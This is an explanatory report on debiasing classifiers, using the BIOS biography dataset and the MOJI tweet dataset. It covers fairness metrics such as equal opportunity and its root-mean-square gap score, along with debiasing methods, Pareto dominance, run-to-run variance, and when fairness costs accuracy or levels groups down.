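# Accuracy, fairness and the choice of a debiased classifier: why no method wins on both, and how the selection rule changes the ranking

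## What is a debiased classifier, and how are its accuracy and fairness scored?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories: an email to spam or not spam, a loan application to approve or reject. Developers usually train it to make as few mistakes as possible on average over a large set of labelled examples. A low average error can hide a high error for one group of people, especially a small group, and researchers have proposed many debiasing methods in response. A debiasing method alters the training data, the training procedure or the finished classifier so that it treats demographic groups more equally. The usual point of comparison is the standard model, which is the same classifier trained for average performance with no debiasing. (Many papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimization.)

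Making a classifier fairer this way often makes it somewhat less accurate, so a debiased classifier is scored on both fairness and accuracy, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other. Each method produces many models. To compare methods, researchers usually pick one model from each first, and the rule they use to pick it can determine which method ranks first.

### Guessing a profession from a biography

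Much of the research uses one dataset, BIOS, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for biographies that open with a name and a job title, and collected 397,340 of them in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier predicts the occupation from the biography with its first sentence removed. The researchers inferred each person's gender from pronouns, so gender is binary in this dataset, a simplification they acknowledge. The task resembles what recruiting software does when it looks for candidates online.

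Their simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of words in a text, correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession has. Across the 28 occupations, the larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifier tended to recognize women relative to men (a correlation of 0.85).

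De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting names and pronouns from the text. The gaps shrank but did not close, and accuracy barely fell. A neural network could still guess the person's gender from the scrubbed text 68.2% of the time, on a sample where chance was 50%. The text still contained words such as "women" and "husband", along with too many weaker clues to list by hand.

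### Three definitions of equal treatment

The figures for surgeons are true positive rates. A group's true positive rate (TPR) for a class is the share of the group's members in that class whom the classifier assigns to it. If the classifier recognizes 71 of 100 male surgeons as surgeons, the rate for men is 0.71.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group, so a classifier that recognizes 71 of 100 male surgeons must also recognize 71 of 100 female surgeons. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. If the classifier wrongly labels 2 of 100 men who are not surgeons as surgeons, it must make that mistake for 2 of 100 such women. Demographic parity depends only on the predictions, whoever the actual surgeons are. If 3 of 100 men get the label "surgeon", then 3 of 100 women must get it.

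Demographic parity fits BIOS badly. Most surgeons in the data are men, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate it. Conduct that few people would call fair can also satisfy it. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) repeats a textbook example of an employer who hires at the same rate from two groups, but selects carefully from one and at random from the other. This satisfies demographic parity, but the employer hires more unsuitable people from the second group.

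Research on BIOS therefore mostly uses equal opportunity, and applies it to all 28 professions because no single profession is the favourable outcome. Han and colleagues treat this extended version as equivalent to equalized odds. That is true with two classes but not quite true with 28, because a classifier could recognize equal shares of male and female surgeons and still mislabel the remaining men as physicians and the remaining women as nurses.

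### From many rates to one fairness score

Twenty-eight professions and two genders give 56 true positive rates, and somebody has to boil them down to one number. The usual recipe for BIOS starts with one profession at a time. For each group, take the distance between its true positive rate and the rate for everyone in that profession, and add up these distances:

gap(profession) = Σ over groups of |TPR(group, profession) − TPR(profession)|

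For the surgeons, the overall rate is about 0.686. Men are 0.024 above it and women 0.141 below, and these distances add up to a gap of 0.165. With two groups, the sum always equals the difference between their rates, here 0.71 − 0.545. Some descriptions average over the groups instead, which only divides every gap by the same constant as long as the number of groups stays fixed.

The next step is to square each profession's gap, average the squares, and take the square root, which gives the root mean square of the gaps. The fairness score is one minus this value, and papers often print it as a percentage. Suppose there were only three professions, with gaps of 0.165, 0.05 and 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.078, but their root mean square is 0.100 because squaring gives the largest gap extra weight. The fairness score is therefore 0.90. Other ways of combining the same rates can change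 which model is rated fairer.

Accuracy is the share of all biographies that the classifier labels correctly. Professors make up about 30% of BIOS and rappers about a third of one percent, so accuracy depends heavily on how well the classifier labels professors, while errors on rappers hardly change it. The fairness score counts each profession equally, whatever its size, so errors on a few hundred biographies can make a model much less fair with little effect on its accuracy.

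Many comparisons use a version of BIOS that combines gender with economic status, which researchers inferred from the wealth of a person's home country, to form four groups. Scores from this version are not comparable with scores from the gender-only version. For the standard model, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) report a fairness of 85.1 on gender alone in *fairlib*, a software toolkit for this research, while Han and colleagues report 55.5 with four groups. Accuracy hardly differs (82.3 and 81.5). Part of the drop in fairness occurs because a sum over four groups has more terms than a sum over two.

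### How debiasing methods work

Shen and colleagues sort the 14 methods in their toolkit into three families by whether they intervene before, during or after training. Nearly every method has a trade-off setting, an adjustable number that controls how much performance the user gives up for fairness. At zero, the method leaves the standard model unchanged.

Balanced resampling adjusts the data before training. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) presents a version called BTEO, which equalizes the groups within each profession, either by discarding biographies from the larger group or by giving the smaller group more weight. With weighting, in a profession with 85 men and 15 women, each woman's biography would count about 3.3 times and each man's about 0.6 times. The trade-off setting controls how far the training data moves from the original mix towards full balance. On BIOS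 with gender alone, balancing fully by discarding left 37,000 of 257,000 training examples. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%, and the gap fell from 16.0 to 9.7 points. Reweighting aims at the same balance and keeps all the data, but it did worse on both measures, with 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points.

Adversarial training (ADV) works during training. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers from which another part predicts the profession. A second network, the adversary, learns to guess the person's gender from the same numbers. The encoder's training then rewards it for good predictions of profession and for bad guesses by the adversary:

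encoder's objective = error on profession − λ × adversary's error on gender

Raising λ, the trade-off setting, puts more pressure on the encoder to remove traces of gender, but the effect is not steady. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, varied λ on a different task, classifying the sentiment of tweets written in African American or Standard American English. As λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, the gaps shrank and accuracy increased. Above roughly 16, the model became more biased again. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the technique as "hard to get right and often touchy", because wrong settings can make training diverge quickly.

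A single adversary may detect only some traces of the protected attribute. Han and colleagues therefore developed DADV, which trains several adversaries at once and penalizes them for relying on similar features. On the tweets, DADV cut the gap in true positive rates to 8.4 points, compared with 13.0 for one adversary and 31.8 for the standard model, and its results varied less from run to run. Its two trade-off settings are λ, as before, and the strength of the similarity penalty. Raising the penalty helps up to a point, but beyond that, training favors differences between the adversaries so heavily that they stop detecting the protected attribute, and both accuracy and fairness suffer.

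Another weakness of ADV is that it can hide gender completely only by hiding some of the profession as well, which is the same problem that demographic parity has. About nine in ten nurses in BIOS are women, so any representation that reveals "nurse" also reveals that the person is probably a woman. A-ADV, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives the adversary the true profession along with the encoder's representation. Revealing the profession then gives the adversary no extra help in predicting gender, so the encoder has to remove only what distinguishes men from women within each profession. This matches equal opportunity much more closely. λ again controls the trade-off, and raising it strengthens the removal within each profession. Like the other adversarial methods, A-ADV drops the adversary after training and does not need anyone's gender to make predictions.

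Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works after training, on a fixed encoder. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) first train a linear classifier to predict gender from the encoder's numbers. This classifier relies on one direction in the space those numbers span, so they flatten the data along that direction, which stops the classifier from predicting gender. They repeat this with a new classifier each round, then retrain only the last layer, which predicts the profession. The trade-off setting is the number of rounds. More rounds remove more information about gender but unavoidably also some about profession. In their test on BIOS with BERT, a pretrained language model that represents each text as 768 numbers, 300 rounds reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

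INLP protects only against linear classifiers. In a separate test on word vectors, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-associated from female-associated words after 35 rounds, but a small non-linear network still could with 85% accuracy. Those rounds may not all be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that on word vectors a single well-chosen projection protects about as well against linear classifiers and disturbs the rest of the space less.

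Setting a trade-off parameter too high can produce a model that is fair but useless. In *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), the fairest INLP model on BIOS had a fairness score of 100.0 and an accuracy of 29.8%. A classifier that labels everyone a professor would score almost exactly the same. Its true positive rate would be one for professors and zero for every other occupation in every group, so there would be no gaps between groups.

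### Why one method yields dozens of models

Researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They train models on the training set, choose among them using the development set, and use the test set only to report how the chosen model does on data that played no part in training or choosing. If they reported its score on the development set instead, a model that got lucky on that data would look better than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues put 65% of the biographies in the training set, 10% in the development set and 25% in the test set, with the same proportions of occupations in each.

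A model's scores can differ between the development and test sets, and fairness tends to change more than accuracy. One INLP model in *Fair Enough* had an accuracy of 80.3% on the development set and 81.4% on the test set, but its fairness was 54.4 on the first and 62.4 on the second. Small groups are a likely reason. In the four-group version, the training set has 221 rappers, of whom about two are women from outside the wealthy countries. The test set is less than half as large, so the true positive rate for that group is probably calculated from one person, if any.

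Researchers train many candidate models because they do not know in advance which value of the trade-off setting, λ, will work. Han and colleagues used values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000. Training also depends on the random numbers that set the network's starting point, and they ran each combination of settings with five random seeds. On BIOS they tried 162 combinations across all their methods, for a total of 810 training runs.

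Each run produces several models, because training passes over the data repeatedly and the network is a working classifier after each pass (an epoch). Han and colleagues illustrate this with two models from a single run of the standard model, taken after the fifth and ninth epochs, with the same settings and seed. Among DJs, the later model treated people from richer and poorer countries about equally, but not men and women. The earlier model was unequal in both respects but recognized more DJs overall. Among paralegals, the earlier model was more equal but did substantially worse for all four groups.

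## When can neither of two methods be called better?

Some comparisons are easy. If one model is both more accurate and fairer than another, anyone who cares only about those two scores should take it. Such a model dominates the other. The full definition also allows for a tie on one score. Model x dominates model y if

accuracy(x) ≥ accuracy(y) and fairness(x) ≥ fairness(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

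This works only if higher is better on both scores, or lower is better on both. *FAROS* (2025), a paper on generating fairer network data, measures unfairness by gaps, where lower is better, and rescales them so that higher is better before comparing models.

If model x is more accurate and model y is fairer, neither dominates the other. Dominance is therefore a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Accuracy alone leaves no pair unranked, because either one model is more accurate or the two tie.

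The Pareto frontier of a set of models consists of the models that no other model in the set dominates. Anyone choosing a model can discard the rest, because for each of them, some model on the frontier is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. But the frontier depends on which models are in the set. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the frontiers in much of this research cover only a restricted set of decision rules. A model on such a frontier may still be worse on both scores than a model nobody has trained.

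### Nine models on two datasets

Shen and colleagues tested the standard model and eight debiasing methods on BIOS, with gender as the only protected attribute, and on MOJI, the tweet-sentiment task from the previous section. This report has not yet described four of the methods. ADADV gives A-ADV several adversaries, as in DADV. FairBatch resamples each small batch of training data to bring the groups' errors closer together, and EO-CLA adjusts the training loss to similar effect within each class. FairSCL uses contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to place some examples close together and others far apart.

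Each score is the average of five runs with different random seeds, except for INLP, which had only one run. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Method | BIOS accuracy | BIOS fairness | MOJI accuracy | MOJI fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.25 ± 0.24 | 85.11 ± 0.81 | 72.30 ± 0.46 | 61.19 ± 0.44 |
| BTEO | 83.83 ± 0.25 | 90.54 ± 0.91 | 75.39 ± 0.14 | 87.75 ± 0.38 |
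| ADV | 81.66 ± 0.22 | 90.74 ± 0.77 | 75.64 ± 0.73 | 89.33 ± 0.56 |
| DADV | 81.85 ± 0.19 | 90.64 ± 0.48 | 75.55 ± 0.41 | 90.40 ± 0.12 |
| ADADV | 81.91 ± 0.34 | 88.96 ± 0.59 | 75.02 ± 0.69 | 90.87 ± 0.17 |
| FairBatch | 82.24 ± 0.13 | 89.50 ± 1.25 | 75.06 ± 0.60 | 90.55 ± 0.50 |
| FairSCL | 82.06 ± 0.16 | 84.27 ± 0.83 | 75.73 ± 0.34 | 87.82 ± 0.43 |
| EO-CLA | 81.78 ± 0.27 | 88.87 ± 0.94 | 75.28 ± 0.50 | 89.23 ± 0.79 |
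| INLP | 82.30 | 88.62 | 73.34 | 85.60 |

On BIOS, BTEO dominates the standard model, with 1.58 points more accuracy and 5.43 points more fairness. The accuracy gain is specific to this setup, since BTEO lost accuracy in the 2021 test described earlier. BTEO also dominates every other method in the table except ADV and DADV, which are about two points less accurate but fairer by 0.20 and 0.10 points respectively. ADV and DADV can't be ranked against each other either, because DADV is slightly more accurate and ADV is slightly fairer. BTEO, ADV and DADV therefore form the frontier. Without BTEO, INLP and FairBatch would also be on it.

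The order is different on MOJI. ADV and DADV are each more accurate and fairer than BTEO, so they dominate it, and all three dominate the standard model by at least 3 points of accuracy and 26 of fairness. Again, neither ADV nor DADV dominates the other, but now ADV is more accurate and DADV is fairer. Five of the nine models are on the MOJI frontier. From most accurate to fairest, they are FairSCL, ADV, DADV, FairBatch and ADADV.

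### What a point of fairness is worth

Ranking BTEO and ADV on BIOS requires deciding how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth. If this weight is w, a model's value is accuracy + w × fairness. ADV is 0.20 points fairer than BTEO but 2.17 points less accurate, so it ranks higher only if w is above 2.17 / 0.20, or about 10.9. On MOJI, DADV is 1.07 points fairer than ADV but 0.09 points less accurate, so it ranks higher if w is above about 0.08. Dominance can't rank either pair, because one method is fairer and the other more accurate, but the weight needed to prefer ADV on BIOS is more than a hundred times the weight needed to prefer DADV on MOJI.

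*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses such a weight, between 0 and 1, to represent the designer's preference and pick a point on the frontier. But not every preference can be expressed as a fixed weight. On BIOS, DADV is not the best choice at any w, because it beats BTEO only when w is above 19.8, and ADV already beats DADV when w is above 1.9. Yet DADV is the right choice for someone who wants the fairest model with at least 81.8% accuracy, because ADV falls just short of that threshold.

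Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cover all such cases by counting as a preference any complete ranking that agrees with dominance wherever dominance applies. They show that every point on the frontier is the single best choice under some preference, so removing any point would make someone worse off. They use a stricter definition of dominance than the one above, in which one algorithm dominates another if its error is no higher for either of two groups and the gap in error between the groups is no larger, with at least one of the three strictly smaller.

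Liang and colleagues open with the example of a hospital algorithm that correctly diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. Suppose 80% of the patients are Blue and the hospital has two alternatives. The first is correct for 80% of Blue patients and 60% of Red patients, and the second for 52% and 50%. A utilitarian, who wants the fewest errors in total, keeps the original. A Rawlsian, who looks only at the group with the higher error, chooses the first alternative. An egalitarian, who wants the smallest gap between the groups, chooses the second, although it is much worse for Blue patients and no better for Red ones. The paper also cites an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of the subjects had preferences like the egalitarian's and chose a more equal division even when it left everyone with less.

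### Differences too small to count

The price of 10.9 rests on a fairness difference of 0.20 points, while the fairness of both models varied by almost a full point from run to run. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 5),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. A difference less than a little over twice this size could easily come from the choice of random seeds. For the fairness of BTEO and ADV on BIOS, the standard error is 0.53, so a difference of 0.20 means nothing. DADV's lead of 0.10 over BTEO means nothing either. BTEO's lead in accuracy over each of them, by contrast, is about 14 standard errors.

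On BIOS, BTEO is clearly more accurate than ADV and DADV, and there is no sign in the runs that it is less fair. BTEO is therefore the sensible choice on this evidence, although the averages alone would leave the three methods unranked. It might still be less fair, since the data are consistent with a true fairness difference of about a point in either direction. BTEO also beats the standard model by about ten standard errors on each score. ADV and DADV are too close on both scores to tell apart.

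On MOJI, ADV and DADV are more accurate than BTEO by 0.25 and 0.16 points, each less than one standard error, and fairer by more than five standard errors. The evidence that they beat BTEO is therefore strong only for fairness. DADV is fairer than ADV by about four standard errors, while ADV is more accurate by about a quarter of one, so DADV is the better choice of the two even though neither has the better average on both measures. These calculations account only for random variation in training.

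### Curves that cross

The table has one model per method, but changing a method's trade-off setting produces many. On a plot of fairness against accuracy, the models that no other model from the same method dominates form a curve. One method is better than another outright if its curve shows at least as much fairness at every level of accuracy and more at some. If the curves cross, each method is better only over a range of accuracy, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the user needs.

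Han and colleagues found such a crossing between A-ADV and DADV on the four-group version of BIOS. Near 80% accuracy, DADV did better, with one setting at 80.4% accuracy and a fairness of about 65, compared with 79.9% and about 61 for A-ADV. At 69.7% accuracy, one setting of A-ADV had a fairness of 78.8, while one of DADV had 73.2. They judge A-ADV better under most conditions, but accept that a crossing rules out calling it better overall.

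It is uncertain where the curves cross, and perhaps whether they do. Fairness at those two settings near 70% accuracy had standard deviations of 7.7 and 6.8 over the five runs, so A-ADV's lead of 5.6 points is little more than one standard error. DADV also had a setting with a fairness of 79.5 at an accuracy of 68.1%, so a user willing to give up another point and a half of accuracy would lose no fairness by choosing it. The curves also cover different ranges. The fairest DADV setting that Han and colleagues picked had a fairness of 88.6 and an accuracy of 61.8%, while the fairest for A-ADV had a fairness of 99.0 and an accuracy of 37.9%. The rule for picking one model from each method determines which parts of the curves are compared, which is why it matters so much in their selection experiment.

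Another approach is to pool the models from all methods and see which methods produced the ones on the frontier. Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, did this for four versions of their method, also called FAIR, and seven rivals. They measured performance by AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. When the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, all six models on the frontier were FAIR models. On a German credit dataset with age as the protected attribute, nearly every method produced at least one of the 16 models on the frontier.

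The number of models a method has on the frontier is a poor guide to whether it is better, although Petrović and colleagues use it that way. Trying more settings for a method can put more of its models on the frontier, and they tried eight for each version of FAIR but only five for most of the other methods. A method with few models on the frontier can also have the best one. With sex as the protected attribute on the German data, FAIR had only one of the 13 models in the combined list for three fairness measures, but that model had the highest AUC (0.804) and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.000, so it dominated the other twelve on those two scores. The test set had only 150 people, however, so the gap of zero may owe much to luck.

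### Three meanings of "no method wins"

Researchers often say that no debiasing method wins, and they can mean three different things.

**Typically, no method has both the best accuracy and the best fairness**, according to Shen and colleagues, and this holds in both halves of their table. On BIOS, BTEO is the most accurate and ADV the fairest, while on MOJI, FairSCL is the most accurate and ADADV the fairest. The lead can be tiny, as with ADV's 0.20-point lead in fairness on BIOS. There are also exceptions. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image datasets, and on two of them a single method had both the best performance and the smallest performance gap between groups.

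**No method's curve lies above all the others.** This claim covers every model a method can produce, so a table with one model per method cannot establish it. It also doesn't follow from the fact that no single model is best on both scores. In the hospital data, the FAIR model with the highest AUC was not the fairest, but the FAIR versions together still supplied the whole frontier, so every rival model was worse than some FAIR model. A-ADV and DADV cross, which is evidence that neither lies above the other throughout. A later section examines the claim that one family of methods, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, reaches the whole frontier.

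**No method leads on every dataset.** BTEO's fall from BIOS to MOJI is a small example, and Tan and colleagues report a starker one. On Facet, where the classifier tells whether a person's face is visible in a photograph, the adversarial method LAFTR had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap between men and women. On HAM10000, where the classifier sorts skin images into malignant and benign, LAFTR had the largest gap between age groups of any method, and its AUC was below the standard model's. Bias Mimicking, a resampling method, had the highest AUC and the smallest gap on HAM10000, though its gap was only 0.03 points smaller than the next method's. On Facet, it had the lowest accuracy. Across the seven datasets, six different methods ranked first for accuracy or AUC.

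Changing the fairness measure can also change which method does best on the same data. In the *FairRF* (2026) experiments, reweighting the data for a logistic regression did best on demographic parity. Another method, applied to random forests, did best on a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, and no method was clearly best on a third measure.

RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed to reduce bias, came closest to winning consistently in the tests by Tan and colleagues. By their count, it did better than the standard model for both groups on all seven datasets. But on five of them, the advantaged group gained more, which widened the gap between the groups. Liang and colleagues use a stricter definition of dominance that counts this gap as well as each group's error, so by that standard RandAugment dominates the standard model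 on only two datasets.

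## Why does fairness often cost accuracy, and when does it cost nothing?

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring demographic parity. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. The bank also has a perfect predictor of who will repay. If it follows the predictor, its approval rates are also 60% and 30%. Demographic parity instead requires it to approve the same share p of both groups.

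If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the bank turns down at least 0.6 − p of group A who would have repaid and approves at least p − 0.3 of group B who will not. Since the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least half the sum:

error ≥ ½ × [(0.6 − p) + (p − 0.3)] = 0.15

The p cancels out, so accuracy can't exceed 85% at any common rate in this range, and outside it the error is larger. The choice of p determines how the errors are split between the groups. At p = 0.3, the bank turns down half of group A's good borrowers and makes no mistakes in group B. At p = 0.6, it makes no mistakes in group A, but out of every 100 people in group B, it lends to 30 who will default.

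Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, any classifier's error rates for the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly belong to the positive class. Overall accuracy can still be high when one group is small. If group B made up 10% of the applicants and the bank approved 60% of everyone, its decisions would be 97% accurate overall but wrong for 30% of group B. A looser requirement reduces accuracy less. If the approval rates may differ by 10 points, accuracy can reach 90% with equal-sized groups, by the same arithmetic.

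Equal opportunity does not reduce this bank's accuracy. The perfect predictor approves everyone who would repay, so the true positive rate is 1 in both groups. It approves nobody who would default, so it also satisfies equalized odds.

### Imperfect prediction

When a predictor makes mistakes, as real ones do, equal opportunity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the bank knows only whether an applicant's credit score is high or low. In both groups, 80% of high scorers repay and 20% of low scorers do. For the base rates to stay at 60% and 30%, two thirds of group A and one sixth of group B must have high scores. The most accurate policy is to approve only the high scorers, which is right for 80% of each group. But the true positive rate is 89% in group A and only 44% in group B, because more than half of the applicants in group B who would repay have low scores.

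Rejecting half of group A's high scorers at random equalizes these rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and nobody in group B gains anything. Raising group B's rate to 89% instead would mean approving four fifths of its low scorers, and accuracy would fall to 60%. Under demographic parity, accuracy would be at most 65%. *Consider the Alternatives* (2021) makes the more general point that equal error rates can conflict directly with accuracy when data are missing or outcomes are uncertain.

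Requiring both kinds of fairness at once is worse. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a limit on how well a classifier can separate positives from negatives, which for yes-or-no decisions is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / difference in base rates

The perfect predictor meets this limit exactly, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. If both gaps are zero, the right side is zero, and the bank approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. So when base rates differ, no useful classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

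### Costs that come from the method

Many methods lose more accuracy than this limit requires. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder to hide group membership on three datasets, two about income and one about reoffending. Most of the resulting classifiers fell well below the limit.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for any method that removes gender from a text representation, because gender and profession are correlated, as with the nurses in BIOS. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) states formally that a method can erase an attribute completely and preserve all the other information only if the attribute is statistically independent of that information.

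But how much is lost depends heavily on the method. Simai and colleagues train an encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the original representation from the encoder's output plus the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder can drop it but has to keep everything else. A penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. On BIOS with BERT, classifiers could then predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, but still predicted profession with about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method, Obliviator, reached about 61% on profession when it used the profession labels and 56% when it didn't. At least 13 points of Obliviator's loss therefore came from the method and not from any overlap between gender and profession.

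The loss of accuracy also depends on the representation. With the language model LLaMA in place of BERT, Simai and colleagues kept about 81% accuracy, although gender remained somewhat easier to guess, at 63%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports some cases of full erasure with no loss on the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that removing just a few dimensions makes the attribute much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often requires neutralizing a large part of the space, which can damage the main task.

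Other methods leave the representation alone and add a penalty for unfairness to the training objective:

objective = classification error + λ × gap between groups

Without the penalty, the bank would approve anyone more likely than not to repay. With it, the bank also approves some group B applicants with lower chances, because each approval narrows the gap. Approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 55% of the time, while rejecting them is a mistake 45% of the time, so approval adds 0.10 expected errors. For someone with a 30% chance, it adds 0.40. Errors therefore rise slowly at first and faster as the gap narrows. A classifier that doesn't take group membership as an input has to move its boundary by changing the weight of features that correlate with the group, which also changes decisions about people in group A who have similar features.

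### When both scores can rise

Debiasing can raise accuracy when the training data are more skewed than the test data. In MOJI's training set, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. A classifier that went by dialect alone would be right 80% of the time on the training set but only 50% of the time on the test set, which is balanced. Discouraging the use of dialect therefore improves both accuracy and fairness, which is why the debiased models beat the standard one so clearly on MOJI. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, varied the skew of the training data and kept the test set fixed. The standard model's accuracy and fairness both changed greatly, while those of most debiased models stayed about the same. The gain in accuracy depends on the balanced test set, though. If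 the tweets a classifier processed in use were as skewed as the training data, discouraging the use of dialect would lower accuracy.

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together when the starting model is weak, because it lies well inside the frontier. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined property tax assessments using 26 million sales across 95% of US counties. Assessors often have little data on each house, so their estimates fall too close to the local average, and owners of cheap houses pay too much tax while owners of expensive ones pay too little. In simulated assessment models, adding more features of the property usually made the estimates more accurate, and when it did, the tax also became fairer more than 99% of the time. The study tested better data rather than a debiasing method, and it measured fairness between cheap and expensive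 houses rather than between demographic groups. Islam and colleagues (2021) found that tuning a model's settings sensibly could, by itself, make the model fairer without making it less accurate.

Biased test labels can make a more accurate classifier look less accurate. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group B would do well at a job, but the labellers marked 20 of those 50 as unsuitable. Measured against these labels, a classifier that judged everyone correctly would score 80% on group B, while one that copied the labellers' prejudice would score 100%.

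*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares methods on a dataset with two sets of labels for 856 students: other people's guesses about how the students would do at school, and their actual results. The researchers trained every model on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. So biased labels can change both which method ranks first and how much fairness appears to reduce accuracy. The dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If the training labels misrepresent one group, a fairness constraint can stop the learner from fitting those labels and lead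 to a classifier that is more accurate on the true distribution.

### Who pays

A drop in overall accuracy doesn't show which group's predictions became less accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at each group separately. They applied eight debiasing methods to five tabular datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, with four types of model. Their main analysis has 32 tasks with one protected attribute each, and they ran every method 20 times on each task, using a new random split of the data each time.

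Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 and fell in 11. The advantaged group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group had a large gain in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and the advantaged group had a large loss in 25.0% to 62.5%. "Large" is defined by Cliff's δ, which measures how consistently runs with a method score above or below runs without it, so a small change can count as large if it shows up in nearly every run.

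On average, FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic training examples, lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate from 0.704 to 0.669 and raised the disadvantaged group's from 0.605 to 0.687. EOP, which adjusts predictions after training to equalize error rates, lowered the advantaged group's rate by 0.043 and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.025. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. The two groups' rates did move in opposite directions, but the gains and losses don't cancel out. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 156 of the 256 combinations. Chen and colleagues treat this as a benefit because the person receives the favourable outcome, but it's doubtful that borrowers benefit from loans they can't repay.

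MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, was also tested on the disadvantaged group alone, with the other group's predictions left unchanged. Compared with applying it to everyone, this made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in 28 of the 32 tasks, and the advantaged group kept more of its favourable outcomes. But the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger in 16 tasks. The one-sided version also raised the overall selection rate by 0.033, compared with 0.023 for the ordinary version, so it is better suited to a bank that can make extra loans than to an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

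Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to the other, as the bank did when it rejected half of group A's high scorers. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that common fairness measures encourage this because they count any narrowing of the gap as an improvement, however it is achieved. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found an extreme form in classifiers trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Nearly all the methods they tested narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy for both men and women, with a larger drop for the group that had been better off.

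Their explanation is that large image models make almost no errors on their training data, so equal opportunity already holds on that data and a constraint applied to it has almost no errors to shift from one group to the other. The gap appears only on new images, where the model generalizes less well for one group. Anything that makes the model less accurate for everyone can still narrow that gap. The tabular results fit this account. Chen and colleagues measured an average training error of 9%, which leaves errors to redistribute, and found the same shifts between groups in the training data as in the test data.

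Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-off group. They generated synthetic faces to make the training data more varied. With 10,000 training images, this raised the accuracy of the worse-off sex from 85.68% to 85.91%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.18 to 24.65 points. The new model is therefore better on worst-group accuracy but worse on equal opportunity. When they divided people by both sex and true label, and generated extra images for whichever of the four groups was doing worst, a trade-off with overall accuracy reappeared. With 160,000 images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%.

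### Is the trade-off inherent?

*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false. People debias a classifier because they believe the data are biased, yet they then measure its accuracy against the same data. That measurement is unreliable if the labels are too biased to learn from.

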